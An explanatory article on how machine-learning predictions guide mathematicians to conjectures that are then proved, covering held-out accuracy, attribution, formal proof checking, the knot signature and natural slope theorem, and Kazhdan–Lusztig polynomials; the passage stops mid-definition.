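# Mathematical proof as validation for patterns found by machine learning

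## What a proof adds to a pattern found by machine learning

Mathematicians use machine learning to look for patterns in large collections of computed examples. They train a model to predict one property of a mathematical object, such as a knot or a graph, from other properties of the same object. Good predictions suggest a connection between the properties, even when nobody can say what it is. In some cases people have then studied the trained model, written the connection down as an exact statement and proved it. The proof shows that the statement is true, whether or not anyone had thought of the pattern before.

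### Training, held-out accuracy and attribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a programmer gathers examples with known answers and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. The training program works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the resulting rule. The network's learned pattern is the regularity in the data that it uses to make predictions once trained.

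Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, illustrate the idea with convex polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces and no dents. In their example, a model is trained to predict a polyhedron's number of faces F from its number of vertices V, number of edges E, volume and surface area. Euler's long-known formula gives the exact answer, F = E − V + 2, so a cube, with 12 edges and 8 vertices, has 6 faces. Volume and surface area make no difference.

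A network can get every training example right by memorizing the answers, so programmers keep some examples out of training and report the held-out accuracy, which is how often the model is right on those examples. Davies and colleagues count a relationship as found when held-out accuracy is statistically above chance. In their work on knots, it was 78%, against a baseline of 25%. Accuracy no better than chance is less informative, because a pattern may exist but be too complicated for the model.

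Even perfect accuracy on held-out examples is evidence only about the kinds of example in the dataset. Suppose every polyhedron in the dataset has exactly three edges meeting at each vertex, as the cube, the tetrahedron and the dodecahedron do. Every edge has two ends, so 3V = 2E, and Euler's formula simplifies to F = E/3 + 2. A network could learn this shorter rule, which doesn't use the number of vertices, and get every held-out example right. But the rule fails for the octahedron, which has 12 edges and 8 faces, because it predicts 6 faces. The training and held-out polyhedra came from the same collection, so the held-out test could not reveal this mistake.

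Attribution methods, also called saliency methods, score how much each input contributed to a model's prediction. Davies and colleagues took the derivative of the loss L with respect to each input xᵢ, dropped the sign, and averaged over all the examples in the dataset:

rᵢ = average of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

A large rᵢ means that the network is sensitive to that input. If a network had learned Euler's formula, the scores for volume and surface area would be near zero, and a mathematician would know to concentrate on V and E. The mathematician would still have to work out the formula, including the fact that F increases with E and decreases with V, because the scores omit the signs.

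### From data to theorem

The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Compute many examples with mathematical software.
2. Train a model to predict one quantity from others, and check its held-out accuracy.
3. Find out what the model relies on, by attribution or some other method.
4. Write an exact claim that would account for it. This is the extracted statement.
5. Search for counterexamples, and go back to an earlier step if one turns up.
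6. Prove the statement.

Until step 6 succeeds the statement is a conjecture, meaning that people believe it and have not proved it.

One of the earliest examples came from string theory, according to the review by Ju and Dong (2026) in *AI for Mathematics*. Researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that weights its inputs to choose between two answers, to a large family of geometries. They used attribution to derive a new conjecture from the fitted model, and mathematicians later proved it. The lecture notes *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still recommend trying simple models before deep networks, because their weights are easy to read and they often predict just as well on structured mathematical data.

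The loop does not suit every problem. Ju and Dong point out that it needs large, representative datasets and an interpreter who knows both machine learning and the relevant mathematics. In May 2026 they also considered its automation limited, since people usually write the final proof, but that judgement now looks outdated. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system in which an agent built on a large language model runs the whole loop: it picks the prediction task, generates the data, trains and interprets small models, searches for counterexamples and attempts proofs. Tested on five problems from a well-known survey of algebraic combinatorics, the system proved new theorems related to four of them.

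The fifth problem yielded nothing new, but it illustrates the middle of the loop. It concerns Kronecker coefficients, whole numbers that each depend on three partitions of a number n. (A partition is a way of writing n as a sum, largest part first.) The agent trained decision trees to predict when a coefficient is zero. The trees relied mostly on the largest part of each partition, which led the agent to a known condition. If the coefficient is not zero, then subtracting each partition's largest part from n gives three numbers, none of which exceeds the sum of the other two. Counterexamples ruled out the obvious next guess, a similar condition on the first two parts.

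Step 3 is probably the least dependable. In another study, Zeng and colleagues report on features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to split a network's activations into separately meaningful pieces. Those features scored 0.9854 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while random combinations of the same activations scored 0.9855. A poor interpretation like this can waste a lot of time, but it cannot make a false statement provable.

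### The network, the statement and the theorem

The network computes a function, which Davies and colleagues write as f̂, and does not itself discover the theorem. For a cube, f̂ might return 5.98 faces, and for a polyhedron with ten thousand faces it might be off by hundreds. A person or a program studies f̂ and then writes the general statement that F = E − V + 2 for every convex polyhedron. This statement covers polyhedra that no dataset will ever contain, and a single exception would make it false. It becomes a theorem once someone proves it, though the statement that is proved may differ from the one that first came out of the model. In the 2021 knot work, the researchers refuted their own first conjecture and proved an amended version.

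A proof turns the extracted statement into a theorem but establishes nothing about the network. Euler's formula is true whether or not anyone trains a network on polyhedra, and proving it doesn't show that a particular network computes E − V + 2. The network that learned E/3 + 2 from a lopsided collection of polyhedra could still have prompted someone to think about edges and faces and arrive at the right formula.

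In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) explains this using the distinction in philosophy of science between the context of discovery and the context of justification. If scientists present a network's output as a finding in its own right, the reasons for the finding lie inside the network, where nobody can examine them properly. If they use the output only to decide where to look, they can justify the finding separately, and the network's opacity no longer matters. Accuracy on held-out data is good enough for deciding where to look. It gives inductive support, which may well be reason to spend months on a conjecture, though in Duede's view it typically falls short of what most disciplines require of a result.

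### Why many confirming cases are not enough

In mathematics, a pattern can hold in many cases and still be false in general. *Propositions*, by Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, gives a standard example: the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The values begin 41, 43, 47, 53 and are all prime up to n = 39, which gives 1601. The claim fails at n = 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41.

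A classifier trained on thirty of those first forty cases and tested on the other ten would score 100% by always answering "prime".

A pattern that holds in far more than forty cases can still be false. In 1769 Euler conjectured that no positive whole numbers satisfy a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. The conjecture stood for 218 years before Noam Elkies refuted it, and one solution is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. Lehman and colleagues also mention the equation 313(x³ + y³) = z³. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers has more than a thousand digits, so a computer trying values in order would never reach it in practice, and every case it checked would fit the false claim that no solution exists.

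The agent that Zeng and colleagues built was studying a test that keeps only part of the geometric data in a problem. It got stuck looking for cases in which the test needed five pieces of data, then six, then seven. The researchers had to direct it to a construction that works for every number from five upwards. That construction proves that no fixed number of pieces is enough for every case, which the agent could not have shown by adding cases one at a time.

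### What a proof consists of

A proof starts from definitions and axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. It then uses rules of inference to derive new statements from earlier ones. For instance, from "P implies Q" and "Q implies R", one may infer "P implies R". A rule must never lead from true statements to a false one, but some plausible rules do. LibreTexts' *Our Axioms* gives the example of inferring "P implies Q" from "not-P implies not-Q", which fails when P is true and Q is false. According to Lehman, Leighton and Meyer in *The Axiomatic Method*, one short list of axioms and a few rules appear to suffice for essentially all of mathematics.

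The formula n² + n + 41 can show how a proof reaches infinitely many cases at once. Let k be any positive whole number and put n = 41k. Then

n² + n + 41 = 41²k² + 41k + 41 = 41 × (41k² + k + 1).

Both factors are bigger than 1, so the value is not prime. Because the argument requires only that k be a positive whole number, it holds at n = 41, n = 82 and every later multiple of 41 without anyone computing the values.

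Human readers miss errors in long proofs. A formal proof is written in a logical language so strict that a program can check every step. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing and checking such proofs. Its users call programs known as tactics to search for the steps instead of spelling out each inference themselves. *The Lean Language Reference* explains that Lean translates the user's text into a much simpler core language, and a small program called the kernel then checks that the result obeys the rules of the logic. Tactics can be complicated or buggy without making the check less reliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof they produce. The guide *What is the kernel?* adds that the kernel is small enough for outsiders to write their own version and recheck everything with it.

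When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A user can also list the axioms that the proof relies on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard ones, and any other axiom on the list is a warning, perhaps that someone left a gap to fill in later. The kernel itself can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes one, fixed in July 2026, that allowed a malicious program to get the kernel to accept any statement, even a false one. Checking a proof also doesn't establish that the formal statement means what its author intended, a separate problem called statement fidelity.

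### A test that does not depend on recognition

People often judge an explanation of a network by whether it makes sense to them. Duede borrows the word "fathomability" for something close to this, the extent to which a person can immediately understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs. Practical methods can rely on a similar judgement. To interpret a neural network, the agent of Zeng and colleagues collects inputs that produce similar activations and proposes a mathematical property that they share. This works if the agent can already express the property. If a network has learned something for which nobody has a concept, the inputs will look like a jumble, just as they would if it had learned nothing. The quantity at the centre of the 2021 knot result had no name until the researchers defined it, so no reviewer could have recognised it in the network beforehand.

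Such cases need a test of a concept whose result does not depend on whether anyone has held the concept before. Held-out accuracy meets this requirement, but it tests predictions on only one distribution of examples and leaves the concept unstated. Proof also meets it, and covers every case. A new concept enters a proof through a definition in older terms. The rules of inference then apply to it exactly as they apply to "prime" or "even", and Lean's kernel handles new and old definitions in the same way.

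Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask whether people can gain mathematical knowledge from a proof that no person can read. They start with the Four Colour Theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 graphs, which a computer spent more than a month checking. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this made the theorem an experimental result, since believing it meant trusting a computer. Duede and Davey side with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who held that the program merely carried out reasoning that Appel and Haken understood at every step, and that relying on it was much like relying on memory for a lemma proved that morning.

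Duede and Davey then replace the program with a neural network that has learned to tell four-colourable graphs from others and has never been wrong. It classifies all 1,834 graphs as four-colourable. In their view the mathematician still does not know the theorem, because nobody can say what procedure the network followed. They compare the network to a genius with a superb record whose explanations nobody can follow. It may be reasonable to believe such a person, but belief based on a track record is not mathematical knowledge. If the network also produces a proof and a transparent checker verifies it, people can know the result even though the network is opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey. Tymoczko would presumably still call that knowledge empirical, but the checker's verdict would not depend on whether anyone had seen the ideas in the proof before.

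Familiarity still matters in other ways. People decide which statements are worth trying to prove, and a theorem about a new concept can be true but trivial. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues have their agent compare each conjecture with the published literature to see whether it is vacuous or follows immediately from something known. A proof also requires an exact statement, and most concepts inside AI models lack one.

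## Knot theory: signature and natural slope

In 2021 the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby of the University of Oxford and machine-learning researchers at the AI company DeepMind used a neural network's predictions to formulate a precise conjecture about knots. The conjecture was false, so they revised it and proved the new version.

### Knots and the signature

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a piece of string with its ends joined. Two knots count as the same if one can be moved and stretched into the other without cutting the string or passing it through itself. People usually draw a knot as a flat diagram in which strands cross over and under each other, and every knot has infinitely many diagrams. A knot invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every diagram of a given knot. If two diagrams give different values, they represent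 different knots.

The signature σ is an algebraic invariant. Its computation starts with a two-sided surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film spanning a loop of wire. Mathematicians choose a basic set of loops on the surface and count how many times each loop links with a copy of every loop in the set, including itself, when the copy is pushed slightly off the surface. These counts fill a square table. Adding the table to its reflection across the diagonal gives a symmetric matrix, and σ is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. (Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain directions.) For the trefoil, the simplest knot, the matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2) and eigenvalues −1 and −3, so σ = −2. For the figure-eight knot, the matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, −2) and eigenvalues √5 and −√5, so σ = 0. The signature of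 a knot is always even.

### The geometry around a knot

Hyperbolic invariants come from the space around a knot. For most knots, this space has a natural geometry with constant negative curvature, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. These knots, which include the figure-eight but not the trefoil, are called hyperbolic. A hyperbolic knot has only one such geometry, so any length or volume measured in it is an invariant of the knot. The volume is finite, about 2.03 for the figure-eight, even though the space extends infinitely far toward the knot.

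Close to the knot, in the region called the cusp, the space is like an endless tunnel that keeps getting narrower. A cross-section of the tunnel is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, but with the flat geometry of a paper parallelogram whose opposite edges are glued together. The meridian is a loop on this torus that goes once around the strand. The longitude is a loop that runs once alongside the whole knot and has linking number zero with it.

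Unrolling the torus onto a plane covers the plane with copies of the parallelogram. Going once around the meridian corresponds to moving along one side of the parallelogram, and going once along the longitude to moving along the other. Each move has a length and a direction, so a complex number can describe it. The meridional translation is μ and the longitudinal translation is λ. By convention the plane is turned so that λ is real, which leaves the three real numbers λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ).

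Another invariant is the injectivity radius, inj. A ball growing around a point outside the cusp eventually touches itself because the space loops back on itself. The injectivity radius is the smallest radius at which this happens for any such point. It is small when the space contains a very short closed loop.

Before 2021 nobody knew of a link between the signature and this geometry. Gukov, Halverson and Ruehle report in *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024) that the theorem linking them surprised some topologists, because the two kinds of invariant seem so different.

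### Predicting the signature

Davies and colleagues guessed that the geometry of a knot would predict its algebraic invariants. They chose to predict the signature because it is a whole number, is well understood and is easy to compute for large knots. They used SnapPy, a program for studying three-dimensional spaces, to compute invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million more from random diagrams with 80 crossings.

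The network took a dozen geometric invariants as inputs, including the volume, the injectivity radius and the two translations. It had three hidden layers of 300 units each and treated every possible signature as a separate category. The team used ordinary settings and did not need to tune them. On held-out knots, the network was right 78% of the time, against the 25% baseline. Every mistake was off by exactly 2, the gap between neighboring signatures, since signatures are even.

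The team then computed attribution scores, retraining the network ten times to see how much the scores varied. The three numbers that describe the shape of the cusp, λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ), scored far higher than the other inputs. Gradient scores like these are not very trustworthy by themselves. Geordie Williamson, who worked on the half of the 2021 paper about symmetry, remarks in a footnote to *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that the technique is apparently very brittle in real-world applications. As a better check, the knot team trained a new network on the three numbers alone. It did as well as the original, which showed that the other inputs added almost nothing to the predictions.

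### From three numbers to the natural slope

The mathematicians now knew where to look but not what the relationship was. According to Buzzard (2025), in *Mathematical reasoning and the computer*, it was not possible to make sense of the learned function in human terms. So they plotted the signature against the three numbers and studied the pictures, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts. They eventually combined the three into a single quantity, which they called the natural slope:

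slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

If the meridian is drawn as a straight line on the flat torus, a straight path that leaves it at a right angle eventually hits it again. By then the path has travelled one longitude minus some number s of meridians, and s is the natural slope. In the unrolled plane, the path is λ − sμ. It is perpendicular to μ, so the ratio (λ − sμ)/μ has no real part, which gives s = Re(λ/μ).

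For example, suppose μ = 1 + i and λ = 12. Then λ/μ = 6 − 6i, and the slope is 6. The perpendicular path is λ − 6μ = 6 − 6i, which is at right angles to μ. The slope does not have to be a whole number, because the path can return to the meridian at a different point from where it started.

When the team plotted the signature σ against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the slope roughly equal to 2σ. A knot with slope 6 should therefore have a signature near 3, which in practice means 2 or 4. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature correctly for 78% of held-out knots, the same as the original network with all dozen inputs.

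The figure-eight knot is the same as its mirror image. Reflecting a knot reverses the sign of both its signature and its natural slope, so both are zero for the figure-eight.

### The first conjecture

The slope and twice the signature are close but rarely equal, so an exact statement had to limit the gap between them. The team's first attempt used the volume. They conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

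|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

The constants must be the same for all knots. Several large datasets, drawn from different distributions, supported the conjecture. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, *The Signature and Natural Slope of Hyperbolic Knots*, Lackenby says the team verified it in millions of cases before disproving it.

The team built knots from braids specifically to try to break the conjecture. A braid is a set of strands hanging side by side and crossing over one another, and joining its top to its bottom can produce a knot. The team generated 35,870 examples with four, five or six strands by repeating a short pattern of twists up to ten times. Knots like these would hardly ever turn up in a random sample.

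No finite set of knots, including the 35,870 examples, could refute this conjecture, because a large enough c₂ would cover every gap in the set. A refutation needs an infinite family of knots and a proof that, for any choice of constants, the gap for some knot in the family exceeds the bound.

The team's mathematical paper, *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), gives such a family, numbered by q = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, so the gap grows roughly like q, while the volume never exceeds a fixed bound.

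The numbers 9 and 8 come from adding q full turns to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction through a ring. Each full turn changes the slope by the square of the number of strands, 3² = 9, but changes twice the signature by only 8 on average. With two strands both changes are 4, and the mismatch occurs only when the number of strands is odd. However many turns are added, the volume never exceeds that of the space around the original knot and the ring together. So each turn widens the gap between the slope and twice the signature by about 1, while c₁ vol(K) + c₂ stays below a fixed number.

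### Why held-out accuracy missed the problem

A random knot is very unlikely to contain a long run of full turns on three parallel strands, so neither the training knots nor the held-out knots had such runs. Checking a second distribution did not help, because random diagrams with 80 crossings lack them too. Davies and colleagues do warn in their methods section that what one learns from a model applies only to the distribution of examples it was trained on.

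Held-out accuracy is an average, so a kind of knot that makes up one in ten million examples has almost no effect on it. The conjecture was about every hyperbolic knot, so its truth depended on the worst cases. The 78% figure therefore did not measure how likely the inequality was to be true. A network could reach 78% whether or not the inequality held, and its mistakes on ordinary knots were unrelated to why the inequality failed.

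The error came from the choice of knots, and a more readable model would not have prevented it. The linear model with the slope as its only input is completely transparent, and anyone looking at it would have reached much the same conjecture.

### The theorem

The repair used the injectivity radius, which was one of the next most important inputs according to the attribution scores. The team proved that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

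|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The heavily twisted knots are no longer a problem. As the number of turns q grows, the length of a closed loop running through the twisted region falls roughly like 1/q². The injectivity radius shrinks with it, so the right-hand side rises roughly like q⁶, while the actual gap rises only like q.

The bound's dependence on the injectivity radius is a weakness of the theorem, but it matters little for typical knots, because their injectivity radius is rarely very small. The team also proved a refined version whose bound depends only on the volume. This version adds a correction to the slope for each short closed loop that links the knot an odd number of times, which matches the pattern in the twisting examples.

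The theorem says that a single constant c satisfies the inequality for all hyperbolic knots. Gukov and colleagues summarize it as "for any hyperbolic knot there exists a constant c" satisfying the inequality. Read literally, that word order makes the statement trivial, because one could choose a large enough c for each knot separately. A proof of the trivial version would also pass a computer check, which would be a failure of statement fidelity.

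The theorem does not give the best value of c. Davies and colleagues know from their data that it is at least 0.23392, since one knot is enough to rule out any smaller value. They think it reasonable to conjecture that c is at most 0.3, but that is a guess from examples, like their first conjecture.

### Why the proof works

The proof connects the signature and the slope through a surface that has the knot as its edge. In outline:

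1. Mark as many points as possible outside the cusp with no two closer together than inj. Balls of half that radius around the points do not overlap, and each has a volume of at least some fixed multiple of inj³. So there can be at most a constant times vol/inj³ points. Using them as corners, divide the space into tetrahedra, whose number has the same kind of limit.
2. Build a surface spanning the knot out of a limited number of pieces, using the tetrahedra as a guide. The surface may be one-sided, like a Möbius strip. Make its edge follow the perpendicular path on the torus as closely as possible. The edge then winds around the knot a whole number of times, p, and p is within 1 of the natural slope. The perpendicular path is short compared with the volume, so following it does not take many extra pieces.
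3. A surface made of few pieces has few independent loops. Call their number b. It is at most a constant times vol/inj³.
4. Apply a formula of Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland, which computes the signature from any spanning surface, even a one-sided one. It says that σ is p/2 plus the signature of a symmetric matrix with b rows and b columns.

A matrix of that size has b eigenvalues, so its signature lies between −b and b. Therefore 2σ and p differ by at most 2b. Since p is within 1 of the slope, 2σ and the slope differ by at most 2b + 1, and increasing the constant in the bound accounts for the extra 1.

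The argument also explains the pattern in the data. The slope measures how the edge of a spanning surface of low complexity winds around the knot. This winding accounts for most of the signature, and the rest comes from the complexity of the surface. The four steps do not use the network or any table of computed knots.

Because of the theorem, the natural slope now gives information about surfaces that have the knot as their edge and are allowed to extend into a fourth dimension. The signature was already known to limit how simple these surfaces can be. The theorem also applies to Dehn surgery, in which one removes a tube around the knot and glues it back differently to make a new three-dimensional space. It implies that the signature restricts which of these spaces can fail to be hyperbolic.

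### Would simpler statistics have been enough?

Within days of the 2021 paper, the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a critical review, *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He argued that deep learning played only a small role in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have sufficed. The team used machine learning to predict the signature and score the inputs. People chose the invariants, designed the datasets, defined the slope, made the conjectures, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof.

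The team's own results partly support Davis, because a linear function of one variable, the natural slope, did as well as their network. But nobody had defined the natural slope when the project began. In terms of the original inputs it is λ Re(μ) / (Re(μ)² + Im(μ)²), which a linear fit to λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ) could only approximate. Davies and colleagues say that a key contribution of machine learning at this stage is the broad set of nonlinear functions a model can learn from enough data. This only partly answers Davis, since decision trees and other standard methods can also fit nonlinear relationships.

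Later work makes the problem look easier still. In 2024, researchers reanalyzed it with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put an adjustable curve on each connection in place of a single weight. In a small network, these curves show how each input affects the output. The researchers' network had about 200 adjustable parameters, compared with about 300,000 in the 2021 network, and was right 81.6% of the time. After they released a first draft, another group found that an ordinary neural network with 60 adjustable parameters could reach 80%.

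The researchers also had software turn the trained curves into formulas, and scored these against the natural slope:

| Formula for the signature | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Natural slope, defined by people | 83.1% |
| Best automatic formula, with nested sines, tangents and exponentials | 84.0% |
| Automatic formula after people specified a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |

The most accurate formula is messy, and it is hard to imagine anyone proving a theorem about it. The slope was slightly less accurate, but it has a geometric meaning that the proof depends on, so accuracy alone would have selected the wrong formula. The software found something resembling the slope only after people told it what form to look for.

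The reanalysis interpreted the 2021 attribution scores as ranking Im(μ) the most important input, but its own network relied mainly on Re(μ). Re(μ) alone gave 65.0% accuracy and Im(μ) alone gave 43.8%. Im(μ) should be a poor predictor by itself because it is the same for a knot and its mirror image, whereas the signature changes sign. Attribution scores can apparently identify the right group of inputs and still rank them misleadingly.

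In another experiment, the researchers let the network search for relationships among all the invariants instead of telling it which one to predict. It found no new relationships, but it recovered the one involving the signature and two others that were already known. So a program could also have chosen the signature as a target, a choice that people made in 2021.

Davis seems to be right that the prediction task did not need a large neural network, but that doesn't make the discovery minor. The theorem would be just as interesting if someone had found it with a decision tree. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022), by researchers working on similar problems, calls it perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory to date. Buzzard counts the work among three examples of neural networks helping people prove new theorems, and he also highly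 recommends Davis's rebuttal.

### Does the network's opacity matter?

Duede uses the knot theorem as his first example of how an opaque network can guide a discovery without weakening the result. In his view, the proof contains all the reasons for believing the theorem.

Duede considers the objection that the project may have succeeded because the network was partly transparent, since the mathematicians found the three important inputs using attribution, which is a way of interpreting the network. He replies that the attribution scores concern only the inputs, whose meanings everyone knew from the start. Attribution saved time, he says, but the team could have tried different combinations of inputs until they found the most predictive ones.

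For this problem he is clearly right. There are only 220 ways to choose three invariants from twelve, and the networks in the reanalysis were tiny, so testing every choice would probably have taken little compute. The reply doesn't apply to every problem. In the other half of the 2021 paper the inputs were graphs, some with hundreds of thousands of nodes, and no one could test every part of such a graph separately. Without attribution, that search might not have been practical.

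The failed conjecture is a harder test of Duede's view because the network's guidance led to a false statement. The only harm was some lost time, since the team could not have proved the conjecture, and trying to disprove it showed them what was missing. The network's opacity did not cause the mistake, as the transparent linear model shows.

Validation is less certain where no proof is available. Duede's second example is a study of earthquakes, in which a network predicted where aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85 and the best existing theory scored 0.583. By comparing the network's predictions with known physical quantities, the scientists found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions, and they used these to improve the theory. Duede says that the improved theory can be justified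 without relying on the network, because it fits the principles of physics, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old one.

That defence is reasonable, but the last of its reasons is the same kind of evidence as held-out accuracy. If the earthquake records had lacked some rare type of earthquake, as the knot data lacked heavily twisted knots, a theory drawn from those records could miss that type too, and testing it on more of the same records would not reveal the problem. The first knot conjecture had passed millions of checks, which would have been enough for it to be accepted in many sciences. Duede's separation between discovery and justification is clearest in mathematics, because a proof doesn't rely on the data that suggested the theorem.

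An opaque model can still cause mathematicians to miss patterns. Equal accuracy does not show that the 2021 network had learned the slope, since two models can both score 78% while making mistakes on different knots. The network might have picked up another pattern that nobody extracted. If misleading attribution scores had hidden the two translations, the mathematicians would have studied other invariants, and no proof would have revealed what they had missed.

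## Representation theory: Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

The other half of the 2021 paper deals with a conjecture from the 1980s. George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer had independently proposed that the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial of a pair of permutations depends only on the shape of a graph associated with the pair. Researchers at DeepMind and the mathematician Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney trained a neural network to predict the polynomials from the graphs. Studying the network led them to a new formula, which they proved, and to a more general version, which they conjectured and which is apparently still open. An internal OpenAI model proved Lusztig and Dyer's conjecture in October 2026.

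### Permutations and Bruhat order

A permutation is an arrangement of the numbers 1 to n, such as 3412. The permutations of n numbers form the symmetric group Sₙ, so S₄ has 24 members. An inversion is a pair of numbers in which the larger one comes first. The permutation 3412 has four inversions, because 3 and 4 both come before 1 and 2, while 1234 has none.

In the Bruhat graph, each permutation is at a height equal to its number of inversions, and an edge joins two permutations whenever swapping two numbers, adjacent or not, turns one into the other. One permutation lies below another in Bruhat order if some path from the first to the second goes up at every step. The interval from x to y consists of all the permutations on such paths, with the edges between them. Its length is the difference in height between x and y.

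For example, the interval from 1324 to 3412 has length 3 and contains ten permutations:

| Inversions | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3412 |
| 3 | 1432, 2413, 3214, 3142 |
| 2 | 1342, 1423, 2314, 3124 |
| 1 | 1324 |

The top and bottom permutations each have edges to all four permutations in the neighboring row. The eight in the middle form a ring in which 1423 lies below 1432 and 2413, 2314 lies below 2413 and 3214, and so on.

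### The polynomials

In 1979 David Kazhdan and Lusztig attached a polynomial P in a variable q to every such interval. Its constant term is 1 and its coefficients are never negative. Representation theory studies symmetries by writing them as matrices, and in several important cases these polynomials describe the structure of its basic building blocks.

For most intervals in S₄, the polynomial P is 1. According to a theorem from the 1990s, this happens exactly when every permutation in the interval has the same number of edges. The interval from 1234 to 2341 has the shape of a cube, with eight permutations and three edges at each, so P = 1. In the ten-permutation interval, the top and bottom have four edges and the others have three, so P cannot be 1; it is 1 + q.

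The polynomials also have a geometric meaning. Each permutation y corresponds to a shape called a Schubert variety, and P measures how far this shape is from being smooth near a point that corresponds to x. For the interval from 1324 to 3412, the relevant part of the shape consists of all points (a, b, c, d) with complex coordinates and ad + bc = 0. The extra q in the polynomial comes from the sharp point where all four coordinates are zero.

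The usual way to compute P starts at the permutation with no inversions and works outward, one swap of neighboring numbers at a time. Each step may need any of the earlier polynomials, including those for permutations outside the interval. This is tedious by hand, but a computer with enough memory can produce billions of the polynomials.

### The combinatorial invariance conjecture

Without its labels, the ten-permutation interval consists of ten dots and sixteen edges. Lusztig and Dyer conjectured that the dots and edges are enough to determine P. For instance, the interval from 2143 to 4231 has the same shape, and its polynomial is also 1 + q. Two intervals with the same shape but different polynomials, in any symmetric group, would refute the conjecture.

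The conjecture is surprising because the usual computation relies on the labels at every step. Before 2021, mathematicians had proved it only in special cases, the main one being lower intervals, which start at the permutation with no inversions.

Mathematicians had suspected this connection for decades, unlike the one in the knot work, but they had no candidate rule for computing the polynomial from the shape.

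### Training a network on unlabelled graphs

Davies and colleagues reasoned that if the conjecture was true, a network given only the shape of an interval might learn to predict its polynomial. They used permutations of up to nine numbers. S₉ alone has many billions of intervals, the largest of which contains all 362,880 permutations. High coefficients are rare, so a random sample would have contained mostly easy cases. The team removed redundant intervals and kept one for each combination of polynomial and graph size, which left 24,322 graphs from S₉. They held out 20% of the data for testing.

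The model was a message-passing network, a type of neural network that works on graphs. For each node, the network received only the number of edges going up and the number going down. In each of four steps, it updated a list of 128 numbers for every node, using the lists of neighboring nodes. The team treated each coefficient of the polynomial as a separate prediction task.

The network predicted the coefficients with what Davies and colleagues call reasonable accuracy. It did much better when they changed the input to emphasize a subgraph suggested by earlier work of Tom Braden and Robert MacPherson. Because information can travel only four edges in four steps, the team took even the first result as some evidence that a general rule existed.

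As with the knots, held-out accuracy was fairly weak evidence for the conjecture and gave no information about permutations of ten or more numbers. The network was more useful as a guide to what the rule might be.

### What attribution found

The team used gradients again, this time to score the nodes. In each graph, they picked the nodes whose scores were in the top 1% across the dataset. They then put the labels back on the graphs and looked at which swaps the edges between these nodes represented.

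Swaps of two consecutive numbers, such as 2 and 3, were less common among these edges than in the graphs as a whole, while swaps involving the smallest or largest number were more common. The team trained the network ten times and found the same pattern. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in ten million tries. The pattern appeared in the predictions of the coefficients of q³ and q⁴, which mathematicians understand less well than the coefficients of lower powers.

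Some difference was to be expected for consecutive numbers, because the definition of the polynomials gives them a special role, but nobody had a reason to expect anything special about the smallest and largest numbers.

The network had no access to the labels, which can't be determined from the shape of an interval, so it cannot have learned a rule about "the smallest number". It must have responded to some feature of the shape that tends to occur where the smallest or largest number moves. The researchers noticed this because they sorted the edges by type of swap, a classification that mathematicians already used, and they might have missed it if they had sorted the edges differently.

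### Hypercube decompositions

The clue suggested cutting an interval in two according to the position of the smallest number. In the interval from 1324 to 3412, the lower part consists of the four permutations that begin with 1, which are 1324, 1342, 1423 and 1432. Deleting the 1 from each leaves an interval of permutations of three numbers, so the lower part is a smaller problem of the same kind.

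Two edges lead up from 1324 to permutations outside this part, one to 2314 and the other to 3124, and both move the 1. These three permutations form a square with 3214, which lies above both 2314 and 3124. Larger intervals can have more edges like these, which form cubes and their higher-dimensional versions, called hypercubes.

Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Combinatorial Invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig Polynomials*, turned this into a definition that does not mention labels. A hypercube decomposition of an unlabelled interval is a choice of a part J that meets these conditions:

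1. J consists of one chosen node, other than the top of the interval, and everything below it.
2. A diamond is a ring of four nodes with one at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom. If J contains two edges of a diamond that share a node, it contains the whole diamond.
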